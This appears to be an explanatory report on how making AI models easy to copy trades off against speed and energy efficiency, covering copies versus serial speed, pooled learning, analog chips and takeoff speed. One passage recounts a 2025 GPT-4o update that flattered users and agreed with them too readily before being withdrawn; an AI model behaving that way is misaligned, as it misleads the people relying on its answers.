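# Easy copying against speed and efficiency in AI design, and what the trade-off does to takeoff speed

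## What is being traded when an AI is built to be easy to copy?

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it to another digital computer that is large enough and run the same AI there, with everything it has learned. Human skill can't be copied this way. A surgeon has to spend years training another surgeon, and the pupil will never be quite the same as the teacher.

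Making an AI easy to copy may mean giving up some speed and energy efficiency. The hardware that would run an AI on the least energy could turn out to be hard to copy it from. Today's AI chips are cheapest to use when they run many copies together, each fairly slowly. This trade-off therefore bears on a long-running dispute among forecasters about how quickly AI would improve once AI systems do AI research themselves.

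### The file and the running copy

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain and compute their outputs through long sequences of simple arithmetic. Each connection in a network has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with random weights and makes an enormous number of small corrections to them until the network's outputs are good. The resulting knowledge is stored almost entirely in the weights, since the program that applies them is short and general.

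A copy, or instance, is one running process that uses a given set of weights. Thousands of people can talk to the same model at once because thousands of copies run side by side, all with the same weights but each with its own conversation in working memory. Duplicating the weights takes little time or money. A model of a trillion weights, at one byte each, would cross a network link of 100 gigabits per second in 80 seconds. But each copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs, so running many copies can still be expensive.

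Digital hardware makes copies exact. A digital circuit reads every voltage as a 0 or a 1 and restores it to a clean level at each step, so small physical differences between two chips don't affect the result. (Real machines sometimes add long sums in a different order, which changes the rounding and can make outputs diverge, but the weights stay identical.) *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, attributes the advantage to people having an AI's complete description as code, which any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run. A copy can include the system's memory state, so it can start with all the experience the original has gathered since training. An operator can also pause a copy for any length of time and resume it on a better machine.

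Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, describes this trade-off in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a 2023 talk. He wrote that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise fabrication, but in return exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

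### What a fixed supply of chips and power can buy

Suppose a company has a building full of chips, a fixed supply of electricity, and a lot of intellectual work to do. It can run more copies of a model. It can also raise each copy's serial speed, which is how fast the copy gets through steps that must follow one another. Engineers usually measure serial speed as a multiple of human speed or in tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model typically produces tokens in sequence. The company can also run a better model, which often means a larger network and more arithmetic per token. Or it can look for hardware that uses less energy per unit of work, and use the saved energy for any of the other three options.

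A little algebra shows how these quantities press on one another. Throughput is the total output per second of all the copies on the given hardware. If *N* copies each run at speed *s*, throughput is *N* × *s*. If each token costs *e* joules, then a power supply of *P* watts can support

*N* × *s* = *P* / *e*.

In an example with round numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, 10 megawatts at one joule per token gives ten million tokens per second. That is enough for 200,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each or 10,000 copies at 1,000. A better model that used two joules per token would halve the number of copies at either speed.

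The equation lets copies be exchanged for speed at a fixed rate only if *e*, the energy per token, is constant. In practice *e* varies with the model, the hardware and how fast the operator runs each copy. A present-day chip uses less energy per token when it serves many copies in the same pass over the weights, but this saving shrinks as each copy runs faster. So the company that wants its copies to run twenty times faster should expect fewer than 10,000 of them. The number of chips sets a separate limit, and the exchange rate between copies and speed varies there too.

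### Frontiers

A Pareto frontier is the set of designs where one quantity can improve only if another worsens. Jacob Cannell's LessWrong post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) gives the example of cars. A heavier car protects its occupants better but burns more fuel. The maker of a badly designed car can make it both safer and more economical, for example with stronger steel or a more aerodynamic shape. Once the maker has used up all such fixes, the car is on the frontier. More safety then requires more mass and therefore more fuel, so someone has to choose between safety and fuel economy.

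Cannell adds that young engineering fields start far from the frontier and drift towards it, so free improvements are common early on and rare later. For example, a new digital chip may be both faster and more efficient than the one before it without making the AI any harder to copy. This shows that the old chip was short of the frontier, but it doesn't disprove the trade-off between copying and efficiency. The trade-off applies only to the best designs available, so a field can go for decades without running into it.

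Cannell argues that the human brain is near a Pareto frontier, and uses this in a case against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. A commenter replied that a Pareto-efficient brain would only rule out improving one property without worsening another, so some other combination of properties might still yield more intelligence on the same power. This is logically correct. A van and a sports car can both be on the frontier for cars, even though the sports car is faster. Similarly, a machine could give up compactness, or the ability to build itself out of food, in exchange for more intelligence. Cannell's case needs further premises about which trade-offs would be worthwhile, and he does supply some, chiefly about the limits of chips and software.

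### Two trade-offs that go under one name

People discussing copying against efficiency often confuse two largely unrelated choices, which this report calls the hardware trade-off and the allocation trade-off.

The hardware trade-off is between exact copying on one side and energy efficiency and speed on the other. Analog hardware favors efficiency and speed. It computes with continuous physical quantities, such as currents, that differ slightly from device to device. Genewein and colleagues list as a disadvantage of digital intelligence that analog computation could in principle be more energy efficient. But a network trained to exploit the quirks of one analog chip has weights that fit only that chip. Hinton calls such computation mortal because the knowledge is lost with the hardware, and Cannell made a similar point in the 2023 exchange below his post.

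The allocation trade-off is between running many copies and running one fast copy, and it arises on ordinary digital chips. The weights remain perfectly copyable either way. The operator decides only how many copies share the chips, and therefore how fast each one runs.

An operator who gives a whole rack of chips to one fast copy tonight can go back to running thousands of slower ones tomorrow, from the same file. A firm that chooses analog chips commits itself when it designs them, possibly years ahead, and no later change of settings will make those chips interchangeable. Evidence about one choice is also poor evidence about the other. The low cost of running many copies on present chips doesn't show whether an analog machine would be cheaper still, and a promising analog prototype doesn't show how fast a digital chip could run a single copy if engineers built it for that purpose.

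If analog hardware ran very fast minds that nobody could copy, how much its owner lost by being unable to copy them would depend partly on how well a few fast minds can substitute for many slow ones. An operator of digital chips also needs to know this to choose between running a few fast minds and many slow ones.

### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways an intellect could far exceed the human one. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly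 qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a post from a 2014 reading group on the book, compares these to the ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

In the company's budget, more serial speed moves an AI towards the speed form, more copies towards the collective form, and better weights towards the quality form. One form is possible without the others. The 2018 paper proposes limiting an AI's memory, clock speed and electricity to keep it safe, but concedes that a machine held to human speed by such limits might still be qualitatively superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more instances of the same system does not make any single instance smarter, though it might be enough to staff organisations that are far more capable than their members.

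According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's chapter puts the components of digital hardware at about ten million times the speed of neurons. That ratio compares individual components, and a mind built from them need not be faster by the same factor. Cannell notes that a conventional chip takes a great many cycles to compute one step of a large network, because it has to keep moving the weights from memory to the arithmetic circuits. The serial speed an AI can reach therefore depends on engineering, not just on transistor speed.

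Bostrom holds that the three forms of superintelligence are directly good at different tasks, but that each could eventually produce the others and so has the same indirect reach. This is plausible over a long enough period but of limited help over a short one. If a collective needs five years to design a fast mind, the world has only the collective's direct abilities during those years.

### Takeoff speed

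Takeoff speed, as Bostrom frames it, is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes the crossover, which in his account is the point when most of the effort that goes into improving the AI starts to come from the AI itself. He counts a takeoff of minutes to days as fast and one of decades to centuries as slow.

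Other writers measure takeoff differently. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. To reach either milestone, the AI must be capable of the tasks, and there must be enough computing power to run the copies that would replace the people now doing them. A laboratory with a model that can do all the tasks, but chips for only a few hundred copies, would not have completed a takeoff. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI at about the human level across the board) and "superintelligence" too vague to use as milestones. She prefers to measure how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar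 year. A forum post on Davidson's model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its effects on the world grow.

The mix of copies and speed matters once AI does AI research. The number of copies limits how many lines of work can go forward at once, and each copy's serial speed limits how soon one result can build on another. Two laboratories with equal throughput but different mixes could therefore advance at different rates.

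How much a faster mind differs from a larger group depends on the work. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. A group has to split the task into parts that can proceed together, and its members then have to spend effort communicating. The post acknowledges that a group's members may bring a variety of knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind might also vary its approach over time.

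Genewein and colleagues set a standard for superintelligence: a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. Ten thousand experts working for ten years supply 100,000 person-years of labour, which the machine would have to match within one year. Either 100,000 copies at human speed or 1,000 copies at a hundred times human speed would supply that much. The better use of a given stock of hardware depends on how many copies must be given up for a hundredfold increase in speed, and on how much of the larger group's effort goes into keeping its members informed. It also depends on the problem. If the solution takes ten years of steps at human speed, and each step needs the result of the one before, the 100,000 copies will be only a tenth of the way through after a year.

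## What does an AI gain from being copied exactly?

Exact copying provides extra labour, though extra copies can't shorten work whose steps must be done in sequence. It also spreads the cost of training, lets an owner use the best available mind for every job, and preserves knowledge when hardware fails. Copies may also be able to learn as a group, although this is the most disputed gain.

Most of these ideas are older than today's AI systems. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discussed emulations, which are software models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's job. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) widened the subject to any mind that runs on a computer.

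### Paying for training once

Sotala compares digital minds with human workers. A child takes nine months to gestate and then two or even three decades to become productive, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A digital mind can start work as soon as someone finds hardware to run it on.

At the lower of those figures, raising a million new workers would cost $216 billion. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a training run costs $1 billion and that a million copies run from the resulting weights. Each copy's share of the training cost is then $1,000, and it falls further as more copies run. But a laboratory that replaces its model after six months can spread that cost over only six months of work.

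Owners can copy part of a mind too. Sotala suggests that digital minds could package a skill as a module and pass it to others, to the extent that skills can be separated. Current neural networks allow something close to this. In *LoRA*, Hu and colleagues (2021) froze the weights of a large model and trained a small set of additional weights for each new task. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, this reduced the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. Any copy of GPT-3 could load the small file, but it would be useless to a different model, because the additional weights work only with the weights they were trained with.

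### Every copy as good as the best

If a hospital could copy its best surgeon, it would have no reason to use anyone else. Shulman went further and suggested copying workers at their best moment, since people work much worse when they are tired, distracted or bored. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly, find the state in which it was most productive, and start a fresh copy from there for each short task. For a longer job, the operator could let one copy learn the background, save it again, and start many copies from that point. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take under an hour, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations.

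Language models already work roughly this way. Each conversation starts fresh, with no fatigue from the last one. An operator can have a model read a long document once, save its working memory, and start dozens of copies from the saved state. So AI developers already have most of this gain.

Shulman expected more from experiments on training. He imagined putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of schooling, testing them all, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. If ability after schooling follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. The experimenter can then copy that one worker to bring the whole workforce up to its level, and the next round starts from there.

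This works only if the tests are good. If test scores correlate at only 0.5 with real ability, half of that 3.2 is luck, and the copies will be only 1.6 standard deviations better at the actual job. Copies of one template also share its blind spots, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Much of what an expert knows never gets into words. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone. Every group that built a working laser had personal contact with people who had already done it.

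When a person with such skill dies, whatever they didn't manage to teach is lost. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process" even between two machines, if one can learn only by mimicking the other's outputs. Copying a network's weights transfers all its skills, including the ones it can't explain. In the abstract of a June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton describes digital minds as immortal because they can survive the total destruction of their hardware if the connection strengths are stored somewhere else.

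The file preserves only what is in the weights. If a copy spends a month learning about a company and keeps that knowledge only in its working memory, it is lost when the operator closes the session, unless somebody saves the memory too.

Copies also begin with the same goals, which Sotala counts as an advantage. Large groups of self-interested people tend to provide too little of what benefits everyone, since each member can leave the work to the others. Copies that shared one purpose and had no interest in their own survival wouldn't need contracts or supervisors to prevent this. But experience can change their values. Shulman proposes deleting copies after a limited time, before their values drift, though this also loses whatever they have learned unless they pass it on first.

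### How copies pool what they learn

Pooled learning is a way for copies to pass on what they learn without explaining it. In its simplest form it takes four steps:

1. All copies start from the same weights.
2. Each copy works through different data and computes a small change to every weight that would have improved its own results.
3. The copies send one another these changes and take the average.
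4. Every copy applies the average, so that all of them have the same weights again.

If there are *K* copies, *w* stands for the weights and *g*₁ to *g*ₖ for the changes that the copies propose, then

new *w* = *w* + *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *K*,

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. When the copies have equal amounts of data, this gives the same result (apart from rounding) as one machine computing a single change from all the data together. Ordinary training on many chips already works like this, so nobody needs to show that it is possible in principle. Hinton credits it with letting chatbots such as GPT-4 learn thousands of times more than any one person.

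In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a columnist objects that training on one server's data may lower a weight while training on another's raises it. This does happen, and averaging the changes resolves the conflict. If one copy's update would raise a weight by 0.02 and another's would lower it by 0.01, the average raises it by 0.005. A single machine training on both sets of data would also average the two changes.

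Averaging has a different drawback, which is that it dilutes what only a few copies learn. The column quotes a comparison Hinton likes to use, in which the copies are like 10,000 people, and whenever one of them learned something, everyone else "automatically knew it". But if only one copy in 10,000 comes across a fact, its proposed change enters the average at one ten-thousandth of its strength. Trainers can partly compensate with larger steps, but steps that are too large make training unstable. Lessons that are common in the data still get through easily, but a rare one may need many repetitions before any copy knows it.

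### Bits in a sentence and bits in the weights

Hinton often compares the bandwidth of pooling with that of speech. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits. Neither of his two abstracts includes a bit count. In the one for the University of Bristol, he claims only that digital minds are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

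Summaries of Geoffrey Hinton's talks differ on how much more information AI copies can share through their weights than a sentence can carry. Stellar Moments, a website, reports that he put a sentence at roughly 100 bits and weight sharing at a billion, a ratio of ten million. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton* also gives 100 bits for the sentence but trillions for the weights, a ratio of at least ten billion. The number of bits shared through weights depends on the size of the model, so the ratio does too.

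Both ratios overstate how much knowledge is transferred. Suppose a model with a trillion weights reads a million tokens, about 4 megabytes of text, and computes a 16-bit change to each weight. The full set of changes is 16 trillion bits long, roughly 500,000 times the length of the text. But it gives another copy with the same starting weights no more new information than the text does, because that copy could compute the same changes from the text alone.

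The longer message saves the recipient the work of learning. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so this model needs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to learn from a million tokens. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes a little over four hours to do that, and every copy that receives the finished change avoids those four hours. The message is 16 trillion bits long however much the sender has read. After a billion tokens, it saves each recipient more than 4,000 chip-hours. A human student must do the learning again, even with an excellent teacher.

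### Moving the weights

A trillion weight changes at 2 bytes each come to 2 terabytes. A link that carries 50 gigabytes per second needs 40 seconds to send them. If the copies compute for 10 seconds between transfers and sit idle during each one, they spend 80% of their time waiting.

The obvious remedy is to exchange less often. Douillard and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, tested this in *DiLoCo* (distributed low-communication training). Each worker, a group of chips with its own copy of the model, trains alone for hundreds of steps, then sends the difference between its current and starting weights. The system averages these differences and applies the result as one large step, with some momentum from earlier rounds. With eight workers on a standard collection of web text, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

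In the example above, 500 steps of ten seconds take 5,000 seconds, so the 40-second exchange wastes less than 1% of the time. The saving matters more over long distances, but on a one-gigabit internet connection the same exchange takes 16,000 seconds, which would still leave the copies idle for about three quarters of the time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard et al., 2025) reduces this idle time by sending the weights in portions, compressing each change to 4 bits, and letting the copies keep computing during the transfer. Compression alone would cut the 16,000 seconds to 4,000, which fits within the 5,000 seconds of computing. In the paper's experiments with models of billions of weights, the bandwidth needed fell about a hundredfold while quality stayed about the same.

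The company Prime Intellect used a related method outside the laboratory to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on up to 14 groups of machines across three continents. According to the company's 2024 technical report, communication fell 400-fold and the machines spent 83% to 96% of the time computing. INTELLECT-1 was a hundredth the size of the model in the example, but communication no longer looks like the main obstacle to pooled learning.

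These results also weaken another of the OhmyNews columnist's objections, that rounding differences prevent copies on separate machines from ever being exactly synchronized. Training that tolerates the errors from compressing changes to 4 bits will also tolerate the much smaller errors from rounding.

### Can copies that have gone separate ways be merged?

Copies that do different jobs for months are harder to merge than copies that average their weights every few minutes. Training a network on one task often makes it slightly worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Sceptics of pooled learning infer that averaging a million copies, each tuned to its own job, could not produce one model that does every job as well as the specialists.

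Their opponents reply that every step of distributed training already merges slightly different fine-tuned models. Large reinforcement-learning systems still learn even when some copies fall several updates behind the rest. The sceptics answer that all the copies in such systems practise the same task. They suspect that a model trained only on DNA sequences would predict DNA better than an equally large model that also had to learn computer code, because the second model would have to divide its capacity between the two.

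The experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. DiLoCo held up well when its workers trained on noticeably different kinds of text, but they all returned to shared weights every few hundred steps. *Model Soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) averaged models that had trained separately on the same task with different settings, and the average was often more accurate than the best single model. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav et al., 2023) combined models that had trained on different tasks. Training had often pushed the same weight up in one model and down in another, so plain averaging lost useful information. The paper's method resolves these conflicts before merging and gets better results, but a single model trained on all the tasks together still did better in the paper's comparisons. So merging works well for copies that have stayed close, and less well the further they have drifted apart.

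An operator can avoid merging by keeping the working copies' weights fixed. The copies could send their most instructive cases to one central training cluster, which would learn from them all and send out an updated model every few hours. If a million copies each returned 4 kilobytes of text a day, the cluster would receive 4 gigabytes, compared with 2 million terabytes if each copy sent its full set of weight changes.

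Copies may be able to share many lessons without changing their weights. For example, a copy that has explored a dead end can leave a one-line note for the others. Sotala expects such notes to work better between copies than between people, because misunderstandings arise when two minds attach different concepts to the same words, and copies have the same concepts. But copies don't have the same context, so one could be baffled by another's notes, just as a programmer can be baffled by code he wrote the night before.

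### Learning from real work

There are also diminishing returns to the number of copies that learn together. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured how training changes with batch size, the amount of data behind each update. Each update is an estimate of the best direction in which to move the weights. More data makes the estimate less noisy, until there is little noise left to remove. Their results roughly fit two formulas:

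steps needed = *S* × (1 + *C*/*B*)

data needed = *E* × (1 + *B*/*C*)

Here *B* is the batch size, *S* and *E* are the minimum numbers of steps and examples, and *C* is a "critical" batch size that depends on the task. When *B* equals *C*, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. With ten times as many copies, and therefore ten times the batch, it takes 1.1 times the minimum. Ten times the copies thus make learning only 1.8 times as fast, while using 5.5 times as much data. The critical size rises as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and the estimates noisier, so a more advanced AI could make use of a larger group of copies.

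Useful feedback from real work is probably scarcer than copies. A program can check the answers when a model trains on mathematics, but when a copy drafts a business plan, the client may say nothing, and the plan may fail two years later for unrelated reasons. The OhmyNews columnist argues that deployed language models don't learn in real time. Their weights stay fixed between releases, and they seem to learn from a user only because the system stores and consults earlier conversations. The columnist adds that turning conversations into better weights isn't simple, even when they contain something worth learning.

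A narrow product can get around this. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and users immediately accepted or rejected each suggestion. Cursor gave the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent, so a suggestion was worth making only if its chance of acceptance was above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Pooled learning from deployment works in this commercial product, but it depends on a task that lasts seconds and ends with clear feedback.

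Weak feedback can make every copy worse at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, partly using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later said those ratings were partly to blame.

Solving the problem for long and varied jobs could have a large effect. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that language models have replaced so few workers mainly because they can't learn on the job. He also argues that a model that could, with copies in every kind of job combining what they learned, might quickly become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. The second claim relies on pooling where the case for it is weaker, because those copies would be doing very different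 work with unclear feedback.

### Does learning itself need copies?

Copying can spread what an AI has already learned or make it learn faster, but reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from rewards, arguably needs many identical copies to work at all. A single attempt is poor evidence because luck can make a good strategy lose or a bad one win. The learner therefore has to try the same strategy many times before it changes anything, and the practical way to do this is to run the strategy on many machines at once. The copies need exactly the same weights so that the average of their results measures a single strategy.

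Baker and colleagues (2019), at OpenAI, offer some evidence for this in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents gradually learned to use boxes and ramps as tools. With the standard batch of 64,000 short stretches of play per update, the agents needed 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach an advanced stage of the game. With batches of 32,000 they needed only slightly more data, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 they never reached that stage.

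Some training methods for language models compare copies of the same model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had a model answer each mathematics question 64 times. Each answer earned credit according to how far its score was above or below the group's average, so the method needed more than one attempt at each question.

Still, one machine could make all 64 attempts in turn before updating its weights, so the method strictly requires only repeated attempts from fixed weights. Animals learn from rewards with one brain each, often from few trials, so large batches may be a requirement of present algorithms more than of learning in general. But copies save a lot of time. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess from 44 million games against itself, which 5,000 specialised chips generated in nine hours. A single machine that took four seconds per game would need more than five years to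 play them.

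## Would faster or more efficient hardware make an AI hard to copy?

Some very fast and efficient chips already run any model from an ordinary file, so speed and efficiency don't by themselves make an AI hard to copy. Analog hardware makes copying harder, especially when the machine learns in place and adapts to its own flaws. Even then, most people who have argued about this think the machine's knowledge could be moved somehow, though they disagree about how hard that would be.

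### Mortal computation

Hinton made the argument in 2022, in his paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* and in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to a ZDNET report of the talk, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2022), he predicted computers that would be both "neuromorphic" (built somewhat like brains) and "mortal". He added that computer scientists dislike the idea because it goes against one of their founding principles, that software should be separable from hardware.

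Digital computers use energy to maintain that principle both in arithmetic and in moving data. To multiply two 8-bit numbers, a circuit must form 64 one-bit products and add them up, and every transistor involved must switch cleanly between 0 and 1, even though a slightly wrong answer would make little difference to a neural network. The engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from off-chip memory took well over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

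An analog chip can avoid much of both costs. In a crossbar array, the usual design, wires run in rows and columns with a small device at each crossing. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) explains that each device's electrical conductance encodes one weight. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. The current through a device is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents that flow into a column add up without any further circuitry:

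*I*ⱼ = *V*₁*G*₁ⱼ + *V*₂*G*₂ⱼ + … + *V*ₙ*G*ₙⱼ

Here *V*₁ to *V*ₙ are the voltages on the rows, *G*₁ⱼ to *G*ₙⱼ are the conductances in column *j*, and *I*ⱼ is the current flowing out of that column. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications in one step without moving any of the weights. Engineers call this in-memory computing, because the memory does the arithmetic.

Copying is difficult because no two devices are quite alike. *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework* (2026) reports tests on memristors, which are devices whose conductance depends on the current that has passed through them. Even memristors of the same type responded differently to the same voltage pulse, by more than chance would explain.

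A machine that learns in place will adapt to such differences, which improves the network on its own chip but makes the copy worse. Suppose a network needs a weight of 0.50, and the device that holds it on chip A acts 10% stronger than its setting. Learning on chip A will settle on 0.455, which acts as 0.50. If the corresponding device on chip B acts 10% weaker than its setting, the copied 0.455 will act as 0.41, which is 18% too low. Writing 0.50 directly to chip B would have made the weight only 10% too low.

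This is why Hinton calls such computation mortal. He also points out that it needs a different way of learning. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This requires an accurate description of what every component did, which nobody has for a chip full of slightly irregular devices. The forward-forward algorithm is an attempt to learn without that description. It runs the network forward twice, once on real data and once on fake data, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake.

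By 2023 Hinton thought that backpropagation scaled much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. Digital copies can also pool what they learn, and for both reasons he concluded that large digital systems were probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. Others have kept working on mortal computation. For example, Ororbia and Friston (2023) reviewed research on brain-like computing and tried to give mortal computation a theoretical foundation in biophysics and cybernetics.

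### The exchange under Cannell's post

Cannell used Hinton's idea in the 2023 discussion of his case against a sudden intelligence explosion. He granted that digital minds' ability to move between machines is one of their great advantages, but said it involves trade-offs. Neuromorphic chips combine memory and logic, so they don't have to keep moving weights around, which slows graphics chips down. They could in principle compute one step of a large network in every clock cycle. But this design favours brain-like networks, which have few steps in sequence and a lot of cheap circuitry working in parallel. According to Cannell, the cheapest and most efficient circuitry of this kind needs analog synapses, and with those "you basically give up the ability to easily transfer the knowledge out".

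Another commenter thought harder copying would be a minor drawback. Copying a messy analog circuit would certainly be harder than copying a file, but the commenter compared the problem to a few years' work for a few hundred graduate students and engineers, far less than creating human-level AI would take. The commenter therefore expected people to solve it almost at once if it became a serious obstacle.

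One of the three methods the commenter had in mind was distillation, which means training a second network to imitate the first. The designers could add taps, or connections that read the signals passing between some of the layers, so that the second network could imitate the first one's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. Taps need not use up the energy savings, because a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights but only 10,000 output signals to read.

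The second method was to distil the network once into an ordinary digital computer, then copy the weights from there onto any number of analog machines. This assumes that engineers can set the analog values even if they can't read them.

The third was to work out the weights by probing. With taps on both sides of a layer, an engineer can switch on one input at a time and measure how much each output changes. In the layer described above, each probe would reveal 10,000 weights, so 10,000 probes would reveal them all. If each probe took a microsecond, probing the layer would take a hundredth of a second, and probing a network of a trillion weights, with 10,000 such layers, would take 100 seconds. Repeating every probe 100 times would reduce random noise tenfold and raise the total to just under three hours. That is slower than copying a file but much faster than raising a human expert.

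These figures assume that the engineer has the taps and that a single number describes each device. Without the taps, the engineer sees only the network's final outputs. Every probe then passes through all the later layers, which makes it much harder to tell which weight caused what. A device's response might also vary with voltage or depend on what the device did a moment ago, in which case the engineer would have to measure a whole curve.

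Cannell largely agreed, pointing out that he had only said "more" mortal and had put the word in scare quotes. He now holds that copying differs mostly in speed and expense, and that the most advanced analog designs make it more expensive. This seems right. If the difference is only in cost, the better design depends on how the cost of copying compares with the savings from running the copies, whereas the original argument suggested a choice between efficient minds and copyable ones.

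A third commenter doubted that anyone would build the uncopyable version. Prototype analog chips include converters that turn analog signals into digital numbers, and the commenter thought analog synapses without a path to such a converter would be very awkward to use.

the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, a LessWrong post from a few months before the exchange, had already suggested combining the methods. An engineer could scan the chip, write the measured values to another chip, and then use distillation to correct what went wrong. The result might be a better replica than distillation alone would give, though still not an exact one. It would also matter less that the copy was inexact if it could do the same work. A person who hires a translator doesn't mind if she would phrase some sentences differently from her colleague.

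### Fast digital chips that still copy exactly

Designers can skip the analog circuits in Cannell's argument, because much of the benefit comes from putting memory next to logic, which doesn't require them. The gears to ascension made the same objection to Hinton, arguing that computing in memory was enough to get the benefits he imagined.

IBM's NorthPole, a research chip from 2023, is entirely digital. It spreads its memory among 256 processing cores, so it doesn't have to fetch weights from outside the chip while running. On a standard image-recognition network, IBM reported that it processed about 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable process. Intel's Loihi 2 is also digital, although it is a neuromorphic chip, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief spikes as real ones do. Both chips load their weights from a file, and a second chip given the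 same file will hold exactly the same network.

Companies already sell access to larger digital chips of this general type. *28th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes a service from Cerebras, whose chip is 57 times the size of a leading graphics chip and has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. The service ran the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 1,800 tokens per second and the 70-billion-weight version at 450. Switching between them only required loading different weights.

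These chips have limited memory capacity because memory made on the same silicon as the logic takes up much more space than ordinary memory chips do. At two bytes per weight, the larger Llama model takes up 140 gigabytes, which would fill more than three of Cerebras's enormous chips. The extra speed therefore makes a large model more expensive to hold, but the model can still be copied exactly.

### Models fixed in silicon

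Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has gone further and built a chip that can run only one model, because the model's weights are part of the circuit. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it. Co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told the publication that the design was "fully digital".

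The first chip, HC1, contains the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims that it produces 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, while using a tenth of the power and costing a twentieth as much to build. An HC1 card draws about 200 watts, so a card serving one user would use around 0.012 joules per token. The measurements are the company's own, and the comparison isn't entirely like for like because Taalas compressed most of the weights to three bits and the rest to six, which Bajic admits made the model's answers somewhat worse. He says the next generation will use a standard four-bit format to address this.

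When a model's weights are built into a chip, every chip of that design holds the same weights. The weights also exist as a file, so the knowledge survives even if every chip breaks. But the owner can't put a different model on an existing chip. Each new copy requires manufacturing another chip, and an update requires a new chip design.

Taalas has tried to make changing the model cheap by altering only two of the chip's metal layers, and says it can go from finished weights to working cards in two months. One of its executives told The Next Platform that training a model costs a hundred times as much as getting a customised chip for it. At that ratio, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million to put into silicon, or $10 per chip if spread over a million chips.

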